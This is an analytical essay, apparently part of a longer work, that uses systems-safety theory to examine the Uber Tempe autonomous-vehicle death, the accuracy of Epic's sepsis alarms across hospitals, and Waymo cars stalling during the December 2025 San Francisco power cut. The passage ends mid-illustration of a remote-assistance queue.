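Control can fail when a controller gives an unsafe command or doesn't give a needed one, often because its model of the process it controls is wrong. It can also fail when a correct command isn't carried out properly, or when feedback is missing, late or misleading. When two controllers share a task, each may leave it to the other.

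An investigator using STAMP asks what each controller had to enforce, what it did, and why that made sense from its position. Kroll and colleagues openly state the assumption behind the last question, that people who run a system are generally acting in good faith and judging as well as they can with the information they have. Leveson similarly holds that people usually have very good reasons for varying how they work. Both views are hard to apply to an employee who was streaming television at the wheel.

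### From the software to the state

The software was responsible for all the driving on its route, including avoiding people. Its sensors reported no faults, but its process model was wrong for most of the approach because the rules for using the sensor data discarded information the car had already gathered. Uber's engineers adopted the braking rule because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, which is dangerous in traffic. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though hard braking was not necessarily the cause.

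The engineers also counted on the operator to deal with emergencies. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. One part of the company was training staff for a danger that another part had left out of the software's design. The other Volvos in the test fleet ran the same software, so they had the same gap.

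The operator had to watch the road and the software's behaviour, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and intervene in an emergency. It is hard to know what she believed. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. Her experience gives some indication. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in late 2017. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert that it was handing over control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. Someone with that experience could easily assume that the car would also give her time in an emergency.

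The operations managers decided how many operators rode in each car and were supposed to check that the operators followed the rules. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The managers believed the tablet had made recording events easy enough for one person to do both jobs. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no one else was there to watch. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

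The change also weakened feedback, because an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Managers had reason to know this mattered, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had examined this operator's recordings before the crash.

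The leaders of the Advanced Technologies Group had to make sure that someone assessed the risks of testing on public roads. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager and so was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were too risky.

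The NTSB compared Uber's practices with a *safety management system*, which is widely used in aviation and has four parts: policies that assign responsibilities, procedures for finding and reducing risks, continual checks that the safeguards work, and training and communication. Uber fell short on all four. For example, its policy was to drug-test operators before hiring them, at random and after a crash, but it had never tested the operator in the Tempe crash. Investigators found no sign that she was impaired, but they treated the missing tests as evidence of how well the company followed its own rules.

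*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the pressure on the programme, drawing on 48 reports about the crash, including company documents and press interviews with staff. Some drivers reportedly felt pushed to maximise their miles. Staff could not halt testing if they saw a safety problem, and new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests. Uber had also disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations.

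Any explanation of why the leaders found this acceptable rests partly on inference. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Leveson argues that people often take a lack of losses as a sign that risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. Bruce Landsberg, vice chairman of the NTSB, made a similar judgement in a separate statement, writing that the company dropped the second person because "everything was going so well" and recording events had become easier. Streetsblog reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the test cars would be for their drivers.

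Arizona had authority over who could test cars on its roads. A 2015 order by the governor allowed testing as long as someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued weeks before the crash, required written assurances from companies testing cars with no one inside, but not from those with an operator. These rules suggest that the state considered a person in the car a sufficient safeguard. Macrae reports that the governor advertised the state's light regulation, and that Uber chose Arizona partly for this reason after California had revoked its licences for flouting the rules there. Since Arizona required no application, it had no routine way of learning that Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

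The federal government listed 12 areas of safety in its guidance and invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but it did not require or evaluate them. By 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permission to test in California alone.

### The ironies of automation

Arizona, Uber's managers and the software all depended on the operator, who seems to have relied on the software. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement is weak. She observed that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but the designers' own errors can then become a major source of trouble. Designers also leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The person who used to do the job now has to watch a machine do it and step in when it fails.

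Bainbridge saw two difficulties with this. The first is that manual skills fade without practice, so the person who takes over may have become worse at the job. The takeover is also likely to come when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. The second is that watching is difficult. Citing earlier research on vigilance, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The NTSB reviews other research finding that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Improving a system that still fails occasionally can therefore make its human monitor less dependable.

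Uber's emergency rule required the operator to handle exactly the cases that the software could not solve within its limits. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

The theory fits the design of the job better than this operator's behaviour. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a usually dependable system too little. But her attention did not simply fade during the drive, since the phone was streaming before the car reached a public road and she looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds more than 20 minutes before the crash. Complacency may have built up over the 73 earlier loops, or she may have ignored the rule from the beginning. Recordings of those trips could have helped show which.

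### Would one change have saved her?

If blame belongs to the software alone, then changes elsewhere should not have helped. For several of them, the evidence indicates otherwise.

| Single change | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software that expects people to cross anywhere and remembers where an object has been | Crash avoided | Uber's simulation with later software |
| No one-second delay, other braking limits kept | Slower impact, death still possible | Calculation below |
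| Volvo's emergency braking left working | Crash probably avoided | Volvo's simulation and an outside test |
| Operator watching the road | Crash probably avoided | Sight lines and braking tests |
| Second person in the car | Plausible, but uncertain | No direct test |
| Dedicated safety manager | Depends on what the manager changed | No direct test |
| State approval before testing | Depends on the conditions | No direct test |

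Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This supports the view that the original software's design was a cause of the death, although Uber was testing its own product and knew which accident it had to prevent. The new version combined several changes, so the simulation does not show which mattered most.

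The classifier, which chose the labels, is the part of the software closest to what earlier sections call the model. It repeatedly mislabelled Herzberg. But the rules that discarded her earlier positions and held back the brakes were in the software around the classifier, and with different rules a wrong label would have mattered less.

Without the one-second delay, the car still could not have stopped before the point of impact, but Herzberg might just have escaped. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from that point. A car with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which is about 27 metres at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The car would have reached the point of impact at roughly 18 mph, about 0.4 seconds later than it did. According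 to Macrae, police calculated that Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at a normal walking pace.

However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and had only 1.2. With that limit, the same calculation gives an impact at about 30 to 35 mph. The delay and the braking limits made each other worse, and removing only the more conspicuous one would probably not have been enough.

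Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise have hit her and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could protect pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Leaving the system on would have required engineering work to resolve the conflicts with Uber's equipment, and the two companies completed that work within nine months of the crash.

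The operator could still have stopped the car in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. In a reconstruction, an officer saw a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for her. Dashboard video doesn't show Herzberg until about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the recording suggests.

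A second person in the car might have spotted Herzberg, though that person's main job was recording events on a laptop. The operator would also probably not have streamed television so freely with a colleague there to witness it. Nobody has tested either effect.

The evidence that different decisions by Uber's leaders or the state would have saved Herzberg is weaker, because those decisions could have done so only by changing something closer to the car. After the crash, Uber hired experienced safety managers, went back to two people in each car, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and resumed testing at no more than 25 mph. This shows that the measures were feasible, but not that a safety manager would have chosen them in 2017. Pennsylvania now asks companies testing above 25 mph for either a second operator or extra training, but it wrote this guidance after the Tempe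 crash and partly because of it. California required operators to be trained and to monitor the car actively, but Uber's written procedures already required this. Stricter rules in Arizona might also have led Uber to test in another state, which would have spared Herzberg but moved the risk elsewhere.

The changes with the best evidence include technical ones, which is consistent with the systems view as well as the software-only view. Several changes could each have been enough to prevent the death, so showing that the software fix would have worked does not make the other failures irrelevant. The software was also still in development, and engineers test such software to find faults they do not yet know about. Teaching it to expect people crossing mid-road removes one fault, but a working emergency brake or an attentive operator also protects against some of those that remain.

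### Who was responsible?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside the crosswalk. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, and there were signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

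Only the operator was prosecuted. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a similar pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

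The description only partly fits the operator in Tempe. She had no influence over the braking rules, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have her work alone, and the car gave her no useful warning. But she could see the road and stop the car, and she knew that the company prohibited phones, so her conviction is not simply a case of blaming someone powerless. The description better accounts for who avoided criminal charges.

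Responsibility for a death doesn't shrink when more people share it. If two people each had a duty to prevent the death and each could have done so, the failure of one doesn't excuse the other. Some people object that nobody is really responsible if engineers, managers, executives and officials all contributed, but a STAMP analysis can identify more responsible people, because it sets out what each controller had to enforce. At Uber they would include whoever approved the move to a single operator after the company had already caught people using phones. Explaining why a decision made sense to the person who made it doesn't excuse it, whether that person was an executive or the operator.

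The objection has force in practice. "Inadequate safety culture" describes a company without naming anyone in it, and to convict a person, prosecutors have to show what that person knew and did. That is easier with a camera recording of a driver than with a series of meetings about staffing. The NTSB cannot hold managers liable instead, since its role is to find causes, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A company that wants its managers to be answerable as well can record who approves each safeguard, and who approves its removal, before the car goes onto the road.

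## Sepsis alarms in different hospitals

The Tempe crash happened once, at one company, so it cannot show how the same software would have performed under different managers. Sepsis alarms come closer to allowing that comparison. Hundreds of American hospitals, many of them running the same model, use software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

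### Epic's model at Michigan

More than half of American hospitals use electronic health record software from Epic Systems. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the score at which an alarm goes off, so the alarm rule is part of the harness rather than the model. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

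Epic told its customers that the model was accurate, but no one outside the company had properly checked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The following breakdown comes from their published totals.

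| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model identified 33% of the sepsis cases (its *sensitivity*) and raised no alarm for 83% of the patients without sepsis (its *specificity*). It raised an alarm for 18% of all patients, and 12% of those flagged had sepsis.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

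The model also added little to what the staff were already doing. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alarm and late antibiotics, so the alarms could have led to earlier treatment for at most 7%. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received antibiotics on time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

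Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low alarm score, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher score would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on which alarm score a hospital chooses. Epic also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

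Part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and left out scores produced after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Like the American health model that used cost to measure illness, Epic's model did well at a task slightly different from the one its users had in mind.

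### How many alarms are right?

Even a model that performed identically everywhere would be more useful in some hospitals than in others. Let *p* be the share of patients who develop sepsis. The share of alarms that are right is

(sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones. Take 10,000 patients in a hospital where 7% develop sepsis, and use the Michigan figures of 33% and 83%. The model raises alarms for 231 of the 700 patients with sepsis and for 1,581 of the 9,300 without it, so about 13% of its alarms are right. (Michigan's own figure was 12% because slightly fewer than 7% of its patients had sepsis.)

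In a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same model raises 66 true alarms and 1,666 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. A nurse there has to check 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with eight in the first hospital, although neither the model nor the nurse is any worse.

Sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals, although the calculation assumes they don't. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. In a hospital with a lot of sepsis, the higher rate of sepsis therefore raises the share of alarms that are correct, while the model's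 lower accuracy reduces it. The hospital has to measure both effects on its own patients to avoid the portability trap.

### Alarms that follow the doctor

A correct alarm can be useless if a doctor has already ordered treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked for this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They scored Epic's first model three times, each time using less of the patient's record.

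| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Signs of treatment included antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture and a test for lactate, which rises in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these signs appeared before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When the researchers excluded every score that followed such a sign, the model did no better than chance.

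The likely reason is that the model's data includes doctors' orders, so its score rises when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Researchers call this *label leakage*. Less information is available early in a hospital stay, which might explain some of the drop, but an AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients.

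If doctors become better at spotting sepsis, such a model's scores after treatment will also look better, and a manager could easily credit the software with the doctors' improvement.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. To compare the four fairly, they set the alarm in each at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

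| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Alarm score | AUC | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

A larger share of alarms were right at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though MetroHealth has the lowest rate of sepsis, which by itself would lead to the highest share of false alarms. This is because the model was much better at recognising patients without sepsis at MetroHealth. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right instead of 20%. The hospitals also set their alarms at very different scores. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have missed many of the cases it caught.

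The new version also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

These results have limits that tend to make the model look better than it is. The model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed did not count as a case. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old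 one.

It is uncertain exactly when sepsis begins. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the definition used to train many models. Clinicians reading about a case have fewer distractions than they would on a ward, but a warning two hours before a patient meets Sepsis-3 may still come later than a good doctor would want to act.

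How researchers count alarms also changes the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned second version silently at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for each true one. When they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift. The paper is a preprint, and the model would probably have done better with local tuning.

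They also simulated a common remedy for too many alarms, muting a patient's alarms for eight hours after the first, and the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early on, and muting then hid the later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it does reduce interruptions. A hospital that adopts it should check which alarms have disappeared, since changing a few lines in the harness can cancel most of the benefit of a better model.

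### Prompt responses at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how Roy Adams and colleagues followed it in five hospitals for two years. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alarms. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alarms, mostly within three hours, and 38% of those evaluated were confirmed cases of sepsis. In response to clinicians' comments, the developers had also changed the system to raise an alarm only after a sign of organ trouble.

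The best-known result, reported in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, is that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alarm within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. That would be a large benefit if the prompt response had caused it.

But nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or slow responses. Clinicians decided which alarms to act on, and their reasons may have been related to the patient's prospects. Suppose that, whatever the staff do, 10% of 100 clear cases die and 20% of 100 confusing ones. If clinicians respond promptly to 80 of the clear cases and 40 of the confusing ones, 13.3% of the prompt group will die and 17.5% of the rest. The difference is more than four points even though responding promptly saved nobody. The bias could also run the other way if staff responded fastest to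 the patients who looked closest to death. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression.

The comparison also leaves out hospitals without TREWS, because both groups of patients had an alarm. It is evidence about responding to an alarm and only indirectly about having one. Testing the effect of having an alarm would require a trial that switches it on in randomly chosen wards or hospitals and leaves it off in others. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one such trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of those given ordinary care. Across 18 studies of alarms in emergency departments, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found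 a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alarm. This makes some benefit from alarms plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the 3.3 points is real.

### Repair work at Duke

TREWS could affect patients' care only when somebody responded to its alerts. At Duke University's hospital, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of another tool, Sepsis Watch, and recorded what it took to get a response. The team that developed Sepsis Watch included engineers and doctors. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) presents the team's own view of using deep learning to support clinical decisions. Elish, who proposed the idea of the moral crumple zone, co-wrote that paper before her study with Watkins.

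Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that the tool disrupted the hospital's social arrangements. Doctors normally decide for themselves which patients need attention. Now a nurse from the rapid response team, which deals with patients who suddenly get worse, was bringing an app's warning to a doctor who hadn't asked for it and might outrank her. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told the press that when doctors asked why the app had picked out a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

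The nurses made the tool usable anyway. They used what they knew of the medical teams' schedules, worked around professional hierarchies and developed new routines for passing on the warnings. Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*, although it didn't restore an earlier way of working. Much of this work was invisible to the hospital and undervalued. That is a practical danger, because a manager who cut the rapid response team would also remove a working part of the AI system without changing the software.

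This account covers one hospital and was written by a researcher who had worked with the tool's developers. It doesn't measure whether the nurses' efforts saved lives, but it does show a mechanism that no accuracy test could detect. Another hospital could install the same model and get the same AUC, and its doctors could still ignore it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which is what designers and managers think happens, from *work as done*, which is what people actually do. In the imagined version, the app flags a patient, the nurse passes on the warning and the doctor treats the infection. The Duke nurses filled the gap between the two, partly by judging when a doctor would listen. A manager who knows only the imagined version has a wrong process model, in Leveson's terms, and may change the system in ways that break it.

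Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, built a wider theory around everyday work in his book *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). Under the traditional approach, which he calls *Safety-I*, organisations try to have as few things as possible go wrong, investigate failures and treat people mainly as a source of error. Under *Safety-II*, they try to have as many things as possible go right. Conditions at work never quite match what the procedures assume, so people have to keep adjusting. Hollnagel argues that these adjustments explain most successes as well as the occasional failure, and that organisations should study how work normally succeeds before asking why it failed. The repair work at Duke is a good example of such adjustments.

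Leveson criticises the theory at length in *Safety-III*. She says that Safety-I is a caricature, because no industry has ever just waited for accidents. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments to prevent infections. She also finds "things that go right" too vague to be a goal. For example, a chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while releasing more poison, and a hospital can serve meals that patients enjoy and still be dangerous.

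Leveson's most serious objection is that people easily mistake a lack of losses for lower risk, as Uber's leaders may have done before the Tempe crash. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. Anyone who studied those earlier treatments as successes would have learned the wrong lesson. She makes similar complaints about the theory of high-reliability organisations, which a later section covers.

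One of Leveson's own cases gives a defender of Safety-II a reasonable answer to the last point. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and nothing had gone wrong. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the electronic record did not say who was responsible, and everyone assumed that somebody else had done it. Leveson says she cannot tell what Hollnagel means by his claim that things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. He seems to mean cases like this one, where the nurse did exactly what had worked before and only the conditions had changed. Before the new operation arrived, someone watching ordinary handovers between doctors and nurses could have noticed how much they relied on shared assumptions.

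The same answer applies to the charge that Safety-II simply celebrates success. In a passage that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel recommends describing everyday successful work and then looking for ways its variations could combine into a loss of control, which is a search for hazards. This doesn't justify the slogan about things going right, because an observer still needs to know which losses to look for, and Leveson's definition of safety provides that. Hospitals studied the nurse's case with Leveson's methods only after the third such incident, which suggests that both kinds of study had started too late.

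The two theories differ less over what to do about a sepsis alarm. Leveson accepts that people have to adapt, but insists that they can do so only if the system's design gives them a way to notice that something is wrong, accurate information while there is still time to act, and the power to intervene. Twenty-four false alarms for each true one make the true one hard to notice. Epic's first model often gave its warning after treatment had begun. A nurse who must persuade a sceptical doctor before treatment can start has only partial power to intervene. Nurses at Duke adapted to make up for what the design had left out, but adapting at the bedside could not have fixed Epic's training data.

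### Model, patients or organisation?

The best evidence of how much performance depends on the model comes from four health systems that tested Epic's revised version while running the old one in the background on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. A hospital could therefore have used another hospital's test to choose between the versions. The gap between the best and worst health systems also shrank, from 0.19 to 0.10, so part of the apparent difference between hospitals was due to a weakness in the old model. The comparison may favour the new version a little, since each health system had tuned it locally and its alarms could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define a sepsis case. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the alarms are unlikely to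 have had a large effect on which patients were counted as cases.

Differences between patients probably explain much of the remaining gap. The revised model did best where sepsis tended to begin before or soon after arrival, and worst in large specialist centres with complicated cases. Similar differences appear within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of the clinical measurements it examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the older studies and attributed 99.7% of the variation in the first model's AUC to something other than chance. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because chance explains almost nothing with more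 than 900,000 patients, and the statistic cannot separate the effects of patients from those of organisations.

Organisations also affect accuracy through the alarm score, the muting rule and the speed of the laboratory that produces the first blood count, but they have more influence on what happens after an alarm. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alarms in 2023, while clinicians evaluated 89% of those from TREWS. If a model caught 60% of sepsis cases and staff were equally likely to respond to true and false alarms, a response rate of 89% would mean that 53% of patients with sepsis got a response to their alarm. At a response rate of 13%, only 8% would get one, and even a perfect model could not raise that above 13%.

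Acknowledging an alarm and evaluating one are different actions, so the real contrast may be smaller. The organisation is also not solely responsible for a low response rate, because staff who have checked many healthy patients have good reason to stop checking. The model's false alarms can therefore lead staff to neglect later ones, so the result can't be divided between model and organisation in fixed percentages. There is strong evidence that the model and the patients both affect accuracy. The organisation may well matter more than either for deaths, the most important outcome, but showing this would take a trial that gave the same model to many hospitals and randomly assigned some of them a team of nurses to follow up the alarms.

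## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, received more requests for help from its cars than its staff could answer. Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Most later drove away by themselves, so the widespread disruption came from cars that were mostly in working order.

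### What the cars were meant to do

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer specific questions rather than watching the cars continuously, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to do. The car can reject their advice, but it still waits for an answer.

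According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they worked well in smaller outages. They make sense for a single car, because a wrong decision at a dark junction could kill someone, while a few seconds' wait does little harm. Even on the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

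The most detailed accounts come from filings to the state regulator by Waymo (2026) and the city (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) also reports text messages the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
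| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
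| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city about stopped cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that the locations he reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on; in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled cars, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

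The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

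Lost phone coverage may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disabled mobile networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that cars lost contact with their base. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both explanations could be partly true, but the city cannot check them against the detailed stoppage records because Waymo claims these are confidential.

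### How a queue forms

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 cars and that its remote staff can clear 50 requests for help a minute. If each request took half a minute, this would require 25 people, or one for every 40 cars. Waymo's ratio is similar, with about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The time per request and the rates at which cars ask for help are invented for this illustration.

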